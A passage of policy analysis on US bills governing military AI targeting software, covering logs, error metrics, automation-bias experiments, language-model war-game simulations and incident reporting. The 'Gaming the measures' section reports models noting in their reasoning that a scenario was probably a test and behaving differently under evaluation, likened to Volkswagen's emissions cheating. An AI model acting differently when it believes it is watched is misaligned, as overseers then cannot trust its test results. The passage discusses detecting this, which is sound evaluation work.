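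The HALO Act has a similar flaw. The first report it requires on how the military has used AI in operations is due six months after enactment, about when its record-keeping duty would take effect. A drafter can avoid this by requiring logging to start at least one reporting period before the first report is due.

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act is worth adapting for military use. It says that a company investigating a serious incident may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. An army at war may need to correct a dangerous fault immediately, but it could first copy the model, its settings and the logs.

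### When logs help an enemy

An enemy could also use a detailed targeting log to learn how to deceive the software. If launchers under tarpaulins score 0.35 and the system displays only labels above 0.60, an enemy who reads the log will know to cover its launchers with tarpaulins. The log could also reveal which areas drones watch, how quickly units strike, which officers approve attacks and, once investigators add outcomes, which mistakes the software made.

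An archive of logs would gather sensitive targeting information in one place and keep it for years, which is a fair objection to logging. However, Maven already holds much of the most sensitive information, including video, detections and current targets, so an enemy who broke into it would learn a great deal even without a log. The archive would mainly add history and known errors, so these need the most protection.

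The Pentagon could keep the outcomes in a separate system, linked to the main log only by nomination numbers, and store the encryption keys elsewhere. Field units could hold a few days of records and send older ones to a more secure site. A drone needs to carry only the entries from its current mission.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends redaction, retention limits or summaries for records that contain sensitive content. Summaries would be enough for many routine users, but an investigator with only a summary of the truck's record might never learn that the second source was the software's own label. For strikes, the full record must be kept, even if very few people can open it.

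The HALO Act's security rules cover the weapon system's hardware and software, which may not include a separate archive. A drafter should extend the rules to wherever the records are stored. The same bill would require the Secretary of Defense to report annually on gaps in the infrastructure for traceability, auditing and forensics. Congress could use that report to check whether secure archives exist before relying on them.

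## Choosing performance measures

The log of nomination 0417, in which software labelled a water tanker a missile launcher, can explain one mistake. To find out how common such mistakes are, someone has to count right and wrong labels over many objects, and the result depends on what they count. A contractor could truthfully call a detector 98 per cent accurate even if two-thirds of the objects it flags are harmless.

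### How often the software is wrong

Suppose the detector examines 10,000 objects in a week, and 100 of them are missile launchers. It flags 95 of the launchers. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 198 tankers, buses and farm machines. Reviewers therefore receive 293 flags.

Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, in this case 95 per cent. It does not measure false alarms, so a program that flagged all 10,000 objects would have perfect recall. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that the software wrongly flags. Here it is 2 per cent, which produces 198 false alarms because 9,900 of the objects are not targets.

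Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is 95 out of 293, or 32 per cent, so a reviewer who opens a flag is about twice as likely to see something harmless as a launcher. Precision does not count missed targets, so a program that flagged only the most obvious launcher would score 100 per cent.

Precision also depends on how common real targets are. If the contractor tests the same detector on 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, the detector will find 4,750 launchers and wrongly flag 100 other vehicles, so its precision will be 98 per cent. With the same error rates in an area with ten launchers among 10,000 objects, its precision would be below 5 per cent. A law that requires contractors to report precision should also require them to report the proportion of real targets in the test.

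Overall accuracy, the share of all objects the software classifies correctly, is the least useful figure. This detector's accuracy is 98 per cent, but a program that never flags anything would reach 99 per cent.

An average can also hide the conditions in which software fails. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early testing, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but Maven's rate was only 30 per cent in snow. A single figure from a mostly dry year would have hidden that drop. These results are old, and they don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

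Calibration is how well the software's confidence scores match its results. If the detector is well calibrated, about 62 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.62 are launchers. According to Just Security, Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for further review. An overconfident detector would send too few. Good calibration alone doesn't make software useful. Since 1 per cent of the objects in this example are launchers, a program that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell launchers from other objects.

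Drift is a change in performance over time, which can happen when, for example, enemy crews start covering launchers with tarpaulins. If that cuts recall from 95 to 40 per cent in the last month of a year, the yearly average is still 90 per cent, assuming the number of launchers is the same each month. Monthly figures would show the fall if somebody checks enough objects each month.

### How often reviewers correct it

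The harm depends on what reviewers do with the 293 flags. The table compares three imaginary teams. The careful team rejects 90 per cent of the false flags and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones. The lenient team rejects only 10 per cent of the false flags and keeps every true one. The third team rejects 62 per cent of all flags at random, without looking at them.

| | Careful | Lenient | Random |
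|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers approved | 90 | 95 | 36 |
| Other objects approved | 20 | 178 | 75 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 18% | 65% | 68% |
| Override rate | 62% | 7% | 62% |

The override rate separates the careful team from the lenient one, but not from the random one. It also changes when the software changes. If the contractor improved the detector so that it wrongly flagged 10 objects instead of 198, the careful team's override rate would fall to 13 per cent even though the reviewers were just as careful. A useful report would therefore separate overrides that removed a false flag from those that removed a real target.

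A commander who counted only destroyed launchers would prefer the lenient team because it approves five more launchers, even though it also approves 158 more harmless objects.

Median review time has a similar weakness. If a team spends two seconds on each of 140 flags and three minutes on each of the other 153, its median review time is three minutes, even though it barely looked at almost half the flags. The share of reviews that last less than, say, five seconds would be more informative.

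Civilian harm per engagement is the number of civilians killed or injured divided by the number of attacks. It is closest to what most people want to know, but it can improve while total casualties rise. If a force causes 10 civilian casualties in 100 attacks one month and 20 in 400 attacks the next, its rate halves while the casualties double. Growth on that scale is realistic. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 targets struck in 40 days during the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, according to Just Security.

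The same measure counts mistakes together with harm that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted, and it misses a mistaken attack on an empty tanker. Precision is therefore needed as well, but it isn't enough on its own, because a correctly identified launcher may be next to a block of flats. According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires AI-specific assessments of civilian harm.

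### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show the detector 300 harmless vehicles and it flags none. Its false-positive rate could still be close to 1 per cent. A detector with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would get all 300 right about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the testers can only rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives roughly the same limit. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The difference matters because a rate of 1 per cent among 9,900 harmless objects produces 99 false flags, about as many as there are launchers.

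This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred video frames of the same parked bus are closer to one trial than to 300. A report of "zero errors" should therefore include how many different vehicles, places and weather conditions the tests covered. Such testing takes time, and Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it.

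### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias partly determines whether real reviewers resemble the careful team or the lenient one. There is little experimental evidence from military settings. The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

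The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants had got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

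Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often, but the size of the difference is less clear because the paper's tables give rates of 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent.

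To separate good switches from bad ones, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. They conclude that the cadets' trust in the software was better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education may be one reason. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft and so needed less advice. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group.

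The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent), according to the figures in the paper's text. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The description had no connection to whether the advice was right in this experiment, although trusting a tested system is normally sensible. If officers behave the same way, reviewers will be less careful when the Pentagon presents a weak test as a rigorous one.

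Neither experiment reproduces a targeting cell. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, no lives were at stake, and the participants were not tired. The comparison group also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Real units might do better because they have more information and training, or worse because commanders want targets quickly.

More accurate software may worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A unit that upgrades its detector should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again. People can also wrongly reject good information, as Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS Vincennes did, so reducing trust is not a solution.

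The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, could produce better evidence. According to Just Security, it would require the Pentagon to study when AI improves or worsens the performance of military personnel.

### Language models in simulated crises

A correct answer is harder to define for a language model that suggests military plans. Drinkall avoided the problem by measuring how often models chose legally protected targets and how much civilian harm they accepted. In the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as decision-makers over several turns in 90 simulated crises across three regions.

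One simulation study of three language models used four performance measures. Two are the rates at which a model chose civilian targets and dual-use targets, which have both civilian and military functions. The other two are the mean and maximum of a score for simulated civilian casualties, adapted from military doctrine. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

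The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with a single question per model would have missed this increase. This suggests that procurement testers should run sessions as long as those staff will have with the software.

These models are now old and were ordinary commercial versions. Drinkall presents the results as a demonstration of the method, not a prediction of how military versions would behave. The number of runs also limits what such a benchmark can prove. An even split would give each model 30 runs, and a model with no breaches in 30 runs could still have a true breach rate of nearly 10 per cent.

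The Pentagon cannot rely on AI companies to have tested their models for military use. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the leading companies largely set their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. The same gap affects image software. A Just Security article on AI targeting and protected emblems raises the case of a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen, which the Israeli military struck in April 2024. A test could measure separately how often software recognises the markings of ambulances, hospitals and aid vehicles, because an average over all objects would hardly change if the software missed every one of these markings.

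### Finding out what a target was

Calculating precision or recall requires knowing which objects really were launchers. After a strike, often nobody knows, because the attack destroys much of the evidence and the wreckage may lie in enemy territory. Some mistakes are also more likely to be discovered than others. UN investigators examined the strike on the school in Minab, but they are unlikely to examine one on an abandoned truck.

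Suppose the force attacks all 110 objects that the careful team approved. Investigators later confirm 40 launchers and 5 mistakes, and cannot classify the other 65. The Pentagon could report an error rate of under 5 per cent by dividing the 5 mistakes by all 110 objects, or 11 per cent by leaving out the unknown cases. The true rate in this example is 18 per cent, but the evidence is consistent with any rate from about 5 to 64 per cent. A law should therefore require units to report confirmed hits, confirmed mistakes and unknown cases separately.

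Missed targets are even harder to count. Five launchers remain among the 9,707 objects that the detector did not flag. If analysts checked a random 300 of those objects, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of finding at least one launcher. Evaluators therefore have to measure recall mainly in tests where they know the targets' locations.

Precision is easier to estimate during operations. Before any attack, analysts could check a random 100 of the 293 flags against intelligence that the software did not use. If the checks were reliable, the estimate would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true precision.

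Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. For five years after becoming law, the bill would require the commander or operator to verify each target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system with a secondary source or with data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Missile defence would be exempt.

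Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as a requirement for a non-AI source, but the text is weaker. In the tanker case, the "second source" was an analyst's note based on the software's own label. Because a person wrote the note, it would arguably pass. The words "not exclusively generated" may also apply only to the data, not the source, which would let one AI program verify another.

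The benefit of a second source depends heavily on whether it is independent of the software. Suppose an independent source rejects 80 per cent of the false flags that the lenient team let through and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones. The share of approvals that are wrong then falls from 65 to 28 per cent. A source that only repeats the software's label leaves that share at 65 per cent. Congress could fix the wording by requiring a source that did not use the software's output.

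An independent source can still be wrong. The outdated intelligence that reportedly led to the Minab strike could have passed the House test if people had compiled it. The rule should also set a maximum age for the second source, which could be minutes for a truck and months for a bridge.

The bill would require the Pentagon to report after one year how far the rule had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That measures the drawbacks of checking but not the benefits. If the report also included how many targets the second source contradicted, and which source later proved right, Congress would have some basis for deciding whether to extend the rule after five years. These figures would also help to answer the objection in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) that human judgment is about more than "who clicks last".

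### Gaming the measures

Once a measure affects a contract or a promotion, people have a reason to improve the number without improving the work. A contractor can raise precision by having the detector display only its most confident labels, but the detector will then miss more launchers. It can also replace the label "launcher" with "military vehicle", which will be right more often but less useful. A unit that must keep its override rate above 20 per cent can reject flags at random. A force that presumes men near a target are fighters will report fewer civilian casualties.

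Some of these tricks are easy to prevent. If a contractor has to report recall and precision from the same test at the same display setting, it cannot improve one without revealing the effect on the other. The Pentagon can also keep its test images secret and change them regularly, so nobody can train a model on them.

A unit can test its reviewers by mixing known examples into their ordinary work, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. If a unit planted 50 false nominations, the careful team would reject about 45 of them and the lenient team about 5. The method works even when nobody can establish what happened on the battlefield. A planted nomination must never reach a weapon, so the software would have to withdraw it as soon as the reviewer responded, or the unit could restrict the method to exercises.

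Planted examples stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them, and tests of language models can fail in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models that wrote in their reasoning that a situation was probably a test. A model that recognises a war game might choose its targets more carefully than it would in a real operation, or less carefully because nobody can get hurt. Either way, its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real operations.

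Volkswagen programmed the software in its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. Independent researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A language model can learn during training to behave differently when it is being tested, without anyone programming it to do so.

Testers can check the official result by replaying real requests from the logs and comparing the answers with those from the official test. If the model recommends a protected site as a target once in 1,000 test questions but ten times in 1,000 replayed requests, the official result is unreliable. Testers can also remove details that make a scenario look artificial and see whether the answers change. Image detectors don't reason about being tested, but they can still do better in tests than in the field if every test takes place on the same desert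 range.

### Who should set the thresholds

Congress also has to decide who sets the minimum acceptable test result. Most of the bills require testing but don't settle that question. Just Security finds that they often don't specify what to test, which benchmarks to use or who should evaluate the systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require realistic testing and sort systems into two risk levels, but the article mentions no required error rate.

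Adam Schiff's HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would divide responsibility for performance measures between two offices. Under section 5, the chief digital and AI officer would write testable requirements with the under secretary for research and engineering, and help develop benchmarks. Under section 6, the director of operational test and evaluation would oversee the standards for realistic tests and judge whether systems the director oversees had met them. Neither section sets a numerical performance threshold.

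The AI officer has a conflict of interest, because a March 2026 memo made the same office responsible for Maven. An official who wants the programme to succeed should not decide how many mistakes it may make. The testing director is more independent and would be the better choice to set that limit, even with a much smaller staff than before 2025.

Section 6 of the HALO Act requires tests with realistic civilian activity, and it applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon. This broad coverage could become more important, because section 218 of the defence bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published on 8 December concerns an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. But section 6 only permits, and does not require, tests of whether operators have enough time to use their judgment and can reject a recommendation. Schiff should change "may" to "shall" in that provision, because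 in the launcher example, reviewers made the difference between 18 and 65 per cent wrong approvals.

The act's exemptions also affect who sets the standard. They apply to section 5 but not section 6, so the testing director would still have to test exempt weapons, probably without requirements from the AI officer. Section 6 would not require a test for software that is not a weapon, so probably neither office would review a detector like the one in the example.

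The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, Elissa Slotkin's bill in the U.S. Senate, comes closest to setting a legal threshold. It would let the Secretary of Defense waive the limits on an autonomous weapon only if the weapon's probability of error did not exceed the documented error rate of trained people doing the same work in the same conditions. Early Maven, with 60 per cent accuracy against the analysts' 84, would probably have failed this test. The standard also allows for difficult conditions such as snow, in which people make more mistakes too.

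Comparing software's error rate with people's doesn't account for the extra mistakes that result when software increases the number of attacks. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. If people and software are both wrong 5 per cent of the time, increasing the number of targets from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of mistakes from 5 to 50. The Pentagon would also have to measure human error rates before making the comparison. The comparison applies only to waivers, and the Senate committee left the waiver out when it adopted Slotkin's limits.

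Lawmakers have good reason to put a numerical threshold in the law. Without one, officials can choose a threshold after seeing the results, and "sufficiently accurate", a phrase in the HALO Act's rules on senior review, can mean almost anything. But a single number would suit very few systems. A minimum precision of 90 per cent would rule out the launcher detector, whose precision is 32 per cent, even though it might help analysts decide where to look. The same minimum would be far too lenient for a weapon that fires without review, since one attack in ten could hit the wrong object.

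Congress could instead set numerical requirements for the process. The law could require testers to use a 95 per cent confidence level, units to check 100 randomly selected flags a month, and the testing director to set thresholds for each system and mission before testing begins. The director would send the thresholds to the armed services committees, in a classified annex if necessary, and explain any later change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that each AI system have a standard document, completed before the Pentagon awards a contract, that lists its assessments, known failures and appropriate uses. The thresholds and results could go in the same document.

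Foreign Policy in Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions. This threshold needs no error rate, so it would work even when nobody knows how many objects the software got right. However, it could remove a useful system during a battle because of a mistake that the software didn't cause, and an enemy might fabricate evidence to trigger a suspension. A narrower rule could suspend only the type of recommendation involved, such as targets based on old files, until someone had checked the remaining recommendations of that type.

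## Reporting incidents and routine results

A rule that suspends software after a serious mistake works only if someone reports the mistake. Whoever drafts the reporting duty has to decide what triggers a report, who files it, how soon and to whom. Under most of the 2026 proposals, Congress could wait months to learn of a mistake like the strike on the water tanker, and under some it might never find out.

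### The timetable in Gillibrand's bill

Kirsten Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4656, has the most detailed deadlines. The timeline below assumes that the Pentagon first uses a category of high-consequence AI on 1 March and that a contractor discovers a problem on 1 June.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 February | Last day to notify the armed services committees of the deployment (15 days before) |
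| 1 March | First deployment |
| 3 March | Last day for a late notice, allowed only in "extraordinary circumstances" (48 hours after) |
| 1 June | Contractor discovers a problem |
| 4 June | Contractor's report is due if the problem is theft, foreign spying, a supply-chain compromise or tampering (72 hours) |
| 8 June | Contractor's report is due if the problem is a security flaw or worrying model behaviour (7 days) |
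| 11 or 15 June | Pentagon's notice to the committees is due (7 days after it receives the report) |

Congress could therefore wait ten days to hear about a stolen model and two weeks to hear about a model that evades its safeguards. The notice of first deployment must summarise the testing and identify the people accountable for decisions. It gives the committees two weeks to ask questions but no power to stop the deployment.

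The bill's list of incidents covers security and model behaviour but does not mention misidentified targets or civilian harm. Two catch-all entries might cover the tanker strike. One includes behaviour that poses a significant risk to "the operations, personnel, or systems of the Department". The death of a civilian driver is not a risk to any of these, although a lawyer could argue that killing civilians damages operations. This entry also covers only behaviour the contractor has not already disclosed. If the company warned the Pentagon at delivery that its detector confuses tankers with launchers, it would have nothing to report under this entry.

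The other catch-all covers any incident that the Secretary of Defense decides requires timely notice. The Secretary could use it to add misidentifications without a new law, but the bill sets no deadline for contractors to report such incidents.

Contractors would send their reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon would then have to pass them to the contracting officer, the AI office and several technology and cyber offices. That list suits reports of a stolen model, but it leaves out the commands that use the software to choose targets. After a targeting error, the software's other users need the warning first. The Secretary may add recipients to the list.

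The bill also contains a drafting error. The Pentagon's seven-day deadline starts from a report "under subsection (b)", but that subsection covers guidance, and contractors report under subsection (c). The error may do little harm, because the deadline also starts when the Pentagon discovers an incident itself, but Gillibrand should correct it.

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a narrower duty. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. A company whose only sale to the Pentagon was a $40 million image detector would be exempt. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a section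 on "insider threat reporting" by large AI contractors in its defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### The tanker strike under the other proposals

Adam Schiff's HALO Act, also in the U.S. Senate, would require the director of operational test and evaluation to keep a central repository of operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended weapon behaviour. The act does not specify who must file reports or how quickly, and it does not mention near misses. It defines an "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The operator in the tanker case intended to hit the truck, believing it was a launcher. If the director used that definition to decide what to include, the repository might omit cases of mistaken identity.

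The HALO Act's twice-yearly reports to Congress are more promising, because they also cover software that is not a weapon and must account for critical incidents. The Act's examples of such incidents are civilian casualties, damage to civilian objects and "other unintended effects inconsistent with the Law of Armed Conflict". The word "other" suggests that casualties count only if they too are inconsistent with the law. On that reading, the Pentagon could omit an honest mistake like the Kabul strike, in which the inspector general found no violation. Schiff could prevent this by deleting the reference to the law.

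Each of these reports covers a full year, so most incidents would appear in two of them, and adding up the totals would count those incidents twice.

The defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would cover the tanker strike most clearly. Section 1501 of the subcommittee's text creates a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk lists the programme among the provisions the full committee approved in June. Incidents include events in which an AI system "causes" unintended harm and those in which a system operates in a way that "could have resulted" in significant harm. The second category includes near misses, and it would apply even if the Pentagon argued that the commander caused the harm by approving the strike.

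An official chosen by the Secretary would receive the House programme's reports "promptly", with no fixed deadline, and decide whether each needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would have to write a plan and confirm that any fixes were in place "before continued operational use". This is the strongest consequence in any of the reporting proposals. It could halt the use of Maven in every command during a war, which would give the official a reason to classify a serious fault as a programme-level matter, for which the Secretary chooses the response.

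Congress would learn much less than that official would. From 2027 to 2031 it would get a yearly report with the number of incidents in each class, a summary of trends and any recommendations, so the tanker strike might appear only as part of a count.

The Senate committee's repository is probably in section 1653 of the committee's bill, which covers human oversight of the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, the repository would also record near misses.

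| Proposal | Would it capture the tanker strike? | Would it capture a near miss? | When would Congress learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Only through a catch-all | Only through a catch-all | Within 7 days of the Pentagon's learning of it |
| Schiff, repository | If it counts as an "operational incident" | Not mentioned | No notice required |
| Schiff, reports | Yes, unless they cover only unlawful harm | Perhaps, as a "failure mode" | In the next six-monthly report |
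| House, section 1501 | Yes | Yes | In a yearly total |
| Senate committee | Probably, as a system failure | Yes | No deadline described |

The Senate Armed Services Committee released the compromise text on 8 December. Readers can check whether it includes the House programme by searching for "2224b", the section number the programme would have in title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces.

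### Triggers and clocks

A near-miss rule can produce more reports than anyone would read. In the launcher example, the careful team rejected 178 false flags a week. Each one could have led to a strike, so the House definition, read literally, would require more than 9,000 reports a year for one detector. Units could instead count routine corrections in their statistics and file a near-miss report only when a wrong target had passed a fixed point, such as the commander's approval, before someone stopped the attack.

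The company that made the detector often can't report a misidentification, because it may never learn what the truck was. The unit or headquarters that assesses the damage will usually know first. But the company may be the first to discover that last month's update made the detector worse at recognising tankers. A mandate therefore needs to require reports from both.

The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. Suppose the driver's family complains two days after the strike and an inquiry confirms the mistake on day 9. If the 72 hours run from confirmation, the report is due on day 12, or never if nobody opens an inquiry. If they run from the first credible allegation, it is due on day 5. In the Kabul case, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes, so the second rule would have required a report more than two weeks before the Pentagon admitted its mistake.

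The bill by Banks and Gillibrand has a similar weakness. According to Vincent, a company must report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is "material", so a slow internal review postpones the deadline. S. 4656 is better because the reporting period can also start when the contractor discovers behaviour that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

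The main objection to short deadlines is that early reports will contain errors. Officers in the middle of a battle also have more urgent work. But a first report can be brief, since the log already holds the model version, the label and the times. Under S. 4656, contractors must report only what they know at the time and provide updates later, but the bill sets no deadline for the updates. A drafter could require an update after 30 days, even if the inquiry is still open and there is nothing else to report.

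Incident reports should go first to other units that use the same model or data, since they may be about to repeat the mistake. An alert to them might be due within 24 hours, a report to the testing director within 72 hours, and a notice to Congress within seven days if someone may have died.

### Cyber incidents and the 72-hour rule

The Pentagon introduced a 72-hour deadline for contractors to report cyber incidents in 2013 and widened it in 2015. Senate investigators found that hackers linked to China had broken into the networks of contractors for Transportation Command, which moves US troops and equipment, at least 20 times in the year from June 2012. The command knew of only two of these intrusions, partly because other agencies had not shared what they knew.

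Contractors now report incidents through a single Pentagon website and must preserve disk images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that investigators can request them. Under the rules, a report is not in itself evidence of poor security. A targeting mandate could adopt all of these provisions, but require contractors to preserve the model and its logs instead of disk images.

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the Pentagon had handled more than 12,000 cyber incidents since 2015. Entries in the department's reporting system were often incomplete, and the department could not always show that it had told the right leaders about critical incidents. These findings mostly concern the Pentagon's own records, so they are better evidence of problems with central repositories than with contractors. It is harder to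 establish how many intrusions contractors fail to report, because a deadline helps identify late reports but not missing ones.

### Aviation mishaps

The best-known success of near-miss reporting is in civil aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

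In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers on behalf of the aviation regulator. Many pilots would not have trusted the regulator with these reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has collected about two million reports.

The US armed forces protect safety information differently, normally by holding two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services may not use statements made under that promise, or the board's conclusions, to discipline anyone. A separate legal investigation collects its own evidence, and its report can go to the families and the public. Both inquiries may use factual evidence such as flight-recorder data.

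The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and now lose fewer than 30 in a typical year. Safety reporting explains only part of the decline, since the fleet is smaller and carriers, aircraft and training have improved. More recently, the rate of serious accidents rose 55 per cent between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to Pentagon figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren released in 2025. Congress could see the increase because the services classify accidents by common rules and divide them by flight hours, but no comparable figure exists for AI-assisted targeting.

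The House programme borrows from this tradition by calling for "non-punitive" reporting. It would protect service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith, but only from punishment based on "that report alone". An operator who admitted approving the truck without looking at the image would still have to worry that investigators would use the admission to find other evidence. The HALO Act would allow anonymous complaints, with no confidentiality for "significant misconduct". It does not define that term, so few operators could be sure in advance whether their complaints would be kept confidential.

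Shielding reports may protect people who were careless with other people's lives. Pilots have a strong reason to report hazards that could kill them, whereas a reviewer in a targeting cell is rarely at risk from a wrong label. Voluntary reports will probably be scarcer in targeting than in aviation, so units should be required to report. Congress could shield what people tell a safety inquiry and leave the logs unprotected. A prosecutor could still use the logs to establish, for example, that an operator had an image open for two seconds, and the safety inquiry would have a better chance of learning why.

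### The yearly civilian-casualty report

Since 2018 the Pentagon has had to report to Congress every year on civilian casualties from US military operations. This is the closest precedent for a routine report on targeting mistakes, but its record is poor.

The report is due on 1 May each year. The one for 2021 came out in late September 2022, almost five months late. It recorded 12 deaths, ten of them from the Kabul strike, which the Pentagon had admitted a year earlier.

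The Pentagon's report for 2020 counted 23 civilian deaths. The public version placed 20 of them in Afghanistan, one in Somalia and one in Iraq, and gave no location for the other. Airwars, which also uses local reports, estimated that US operations had killed at least 102 civilians that year. The Pentagon counts a death only when it finds that US forces more likely than not caused it. This standard explains some of the difference, but outsiders cannot tell how much without a list of incidents. The Pentagon's report also added more than 60 deaths from 2017 to 2019 that earlier editions had missed.

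Some cases did not reach the public for years. In March 2019 a US aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, the last stronghold of Islamic State in Syria. The report for 2019 did not mention the strike, which the military first acknowledged in November 2021, when The New York Times was about to publish an investigation. A later Army review concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians. Nobody was punished, although the review also found that failures to follow policy at several levels of command had delayed the reporting.

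A new mandate can guard against some of these failures. It can require the Pentagon to publish the figures it has on the due date and list any inquiries that are still open. Each incident should have a number, a date, a district and a status, so that a group like Airwars can match it to its own records. To reduce the number of unreported incidents, the software could open an incident file whenever someone enters an outcome that contradicts the original label. In the tanker case, entering "water tanker" under nomination 0417 would open a file. Since an officer could avoid this by leaving the outcome blank, outsiders also need a way to submit allegations that the Pentagon must number and answer.

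### Routine results

Incident reports alone can't show whether targeting software is getting better. A rise from 40 reported misidentifications to 80 could mean that units handled more nominations, that the software got worse or that people became more willing to report. The House programme's yearly report must include the number of incident reports but doesn't have to include the number of nominations. Without that number, Congress could not tell whether heavier use explained such a rise.

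Gillibrand's bill requires a yearly briefing on approvals and safeguards, which need not include results. Schiff's six-monthly reports must assess performance, but the Pentagon can do that in a paragraph of prose. A short standard form would be more useful, and could list the number of nominations, overrides, approvals and near misses, followed by the number of confirmed hits, confirmed mistakes and cases with unknown outcomes.

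Units should have to file the form even when they have no errors to report. An auditor can check a report of no errors in 5,000 nominations against the unit's logs, whereas a missing form could mean that nobody looked. A sudden rise in reported errors should not by itself count against a unit, because commanders would quickly learn to keep the number down.

Congress also needs the figures more often than once a year. Section 1512 of the House subcommittee's text is meant to let the Pentagon deploy new AI models on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. By the time a yearly report reached Congress, the model whose mistakes it described could be several versions out of date. Quarterly figures for each version would show whether it was better than the last.

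## Inspecting classified records

Quarterly figures on targeting errors are of little use unless someone outside the unit can check them against the logs. Most logs will be classified, and some will contain a company's proprietary information. An inspector therefore needs the legal right to see the logs, clearance for each kind of secret in them, and enough staff to read them.

### Why a full record is secret

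The record of nomination 0417, in which software labelled a water tanker a missile launcher, would contain several kinds of secret. The video frame shows how much detail the drone's camera can make out and from how far away. The file on the warehouse may be based on an informant or an intercepted phone call. If the commander approved the strike without asking a superior, the record shows how much expected civilian harm the rules of engagement let that officer accept. An enemy who knew the limit could park launchers where an attack would exceed it. Part of the file may come from an ally, who normally has the right to decide who else sees it.

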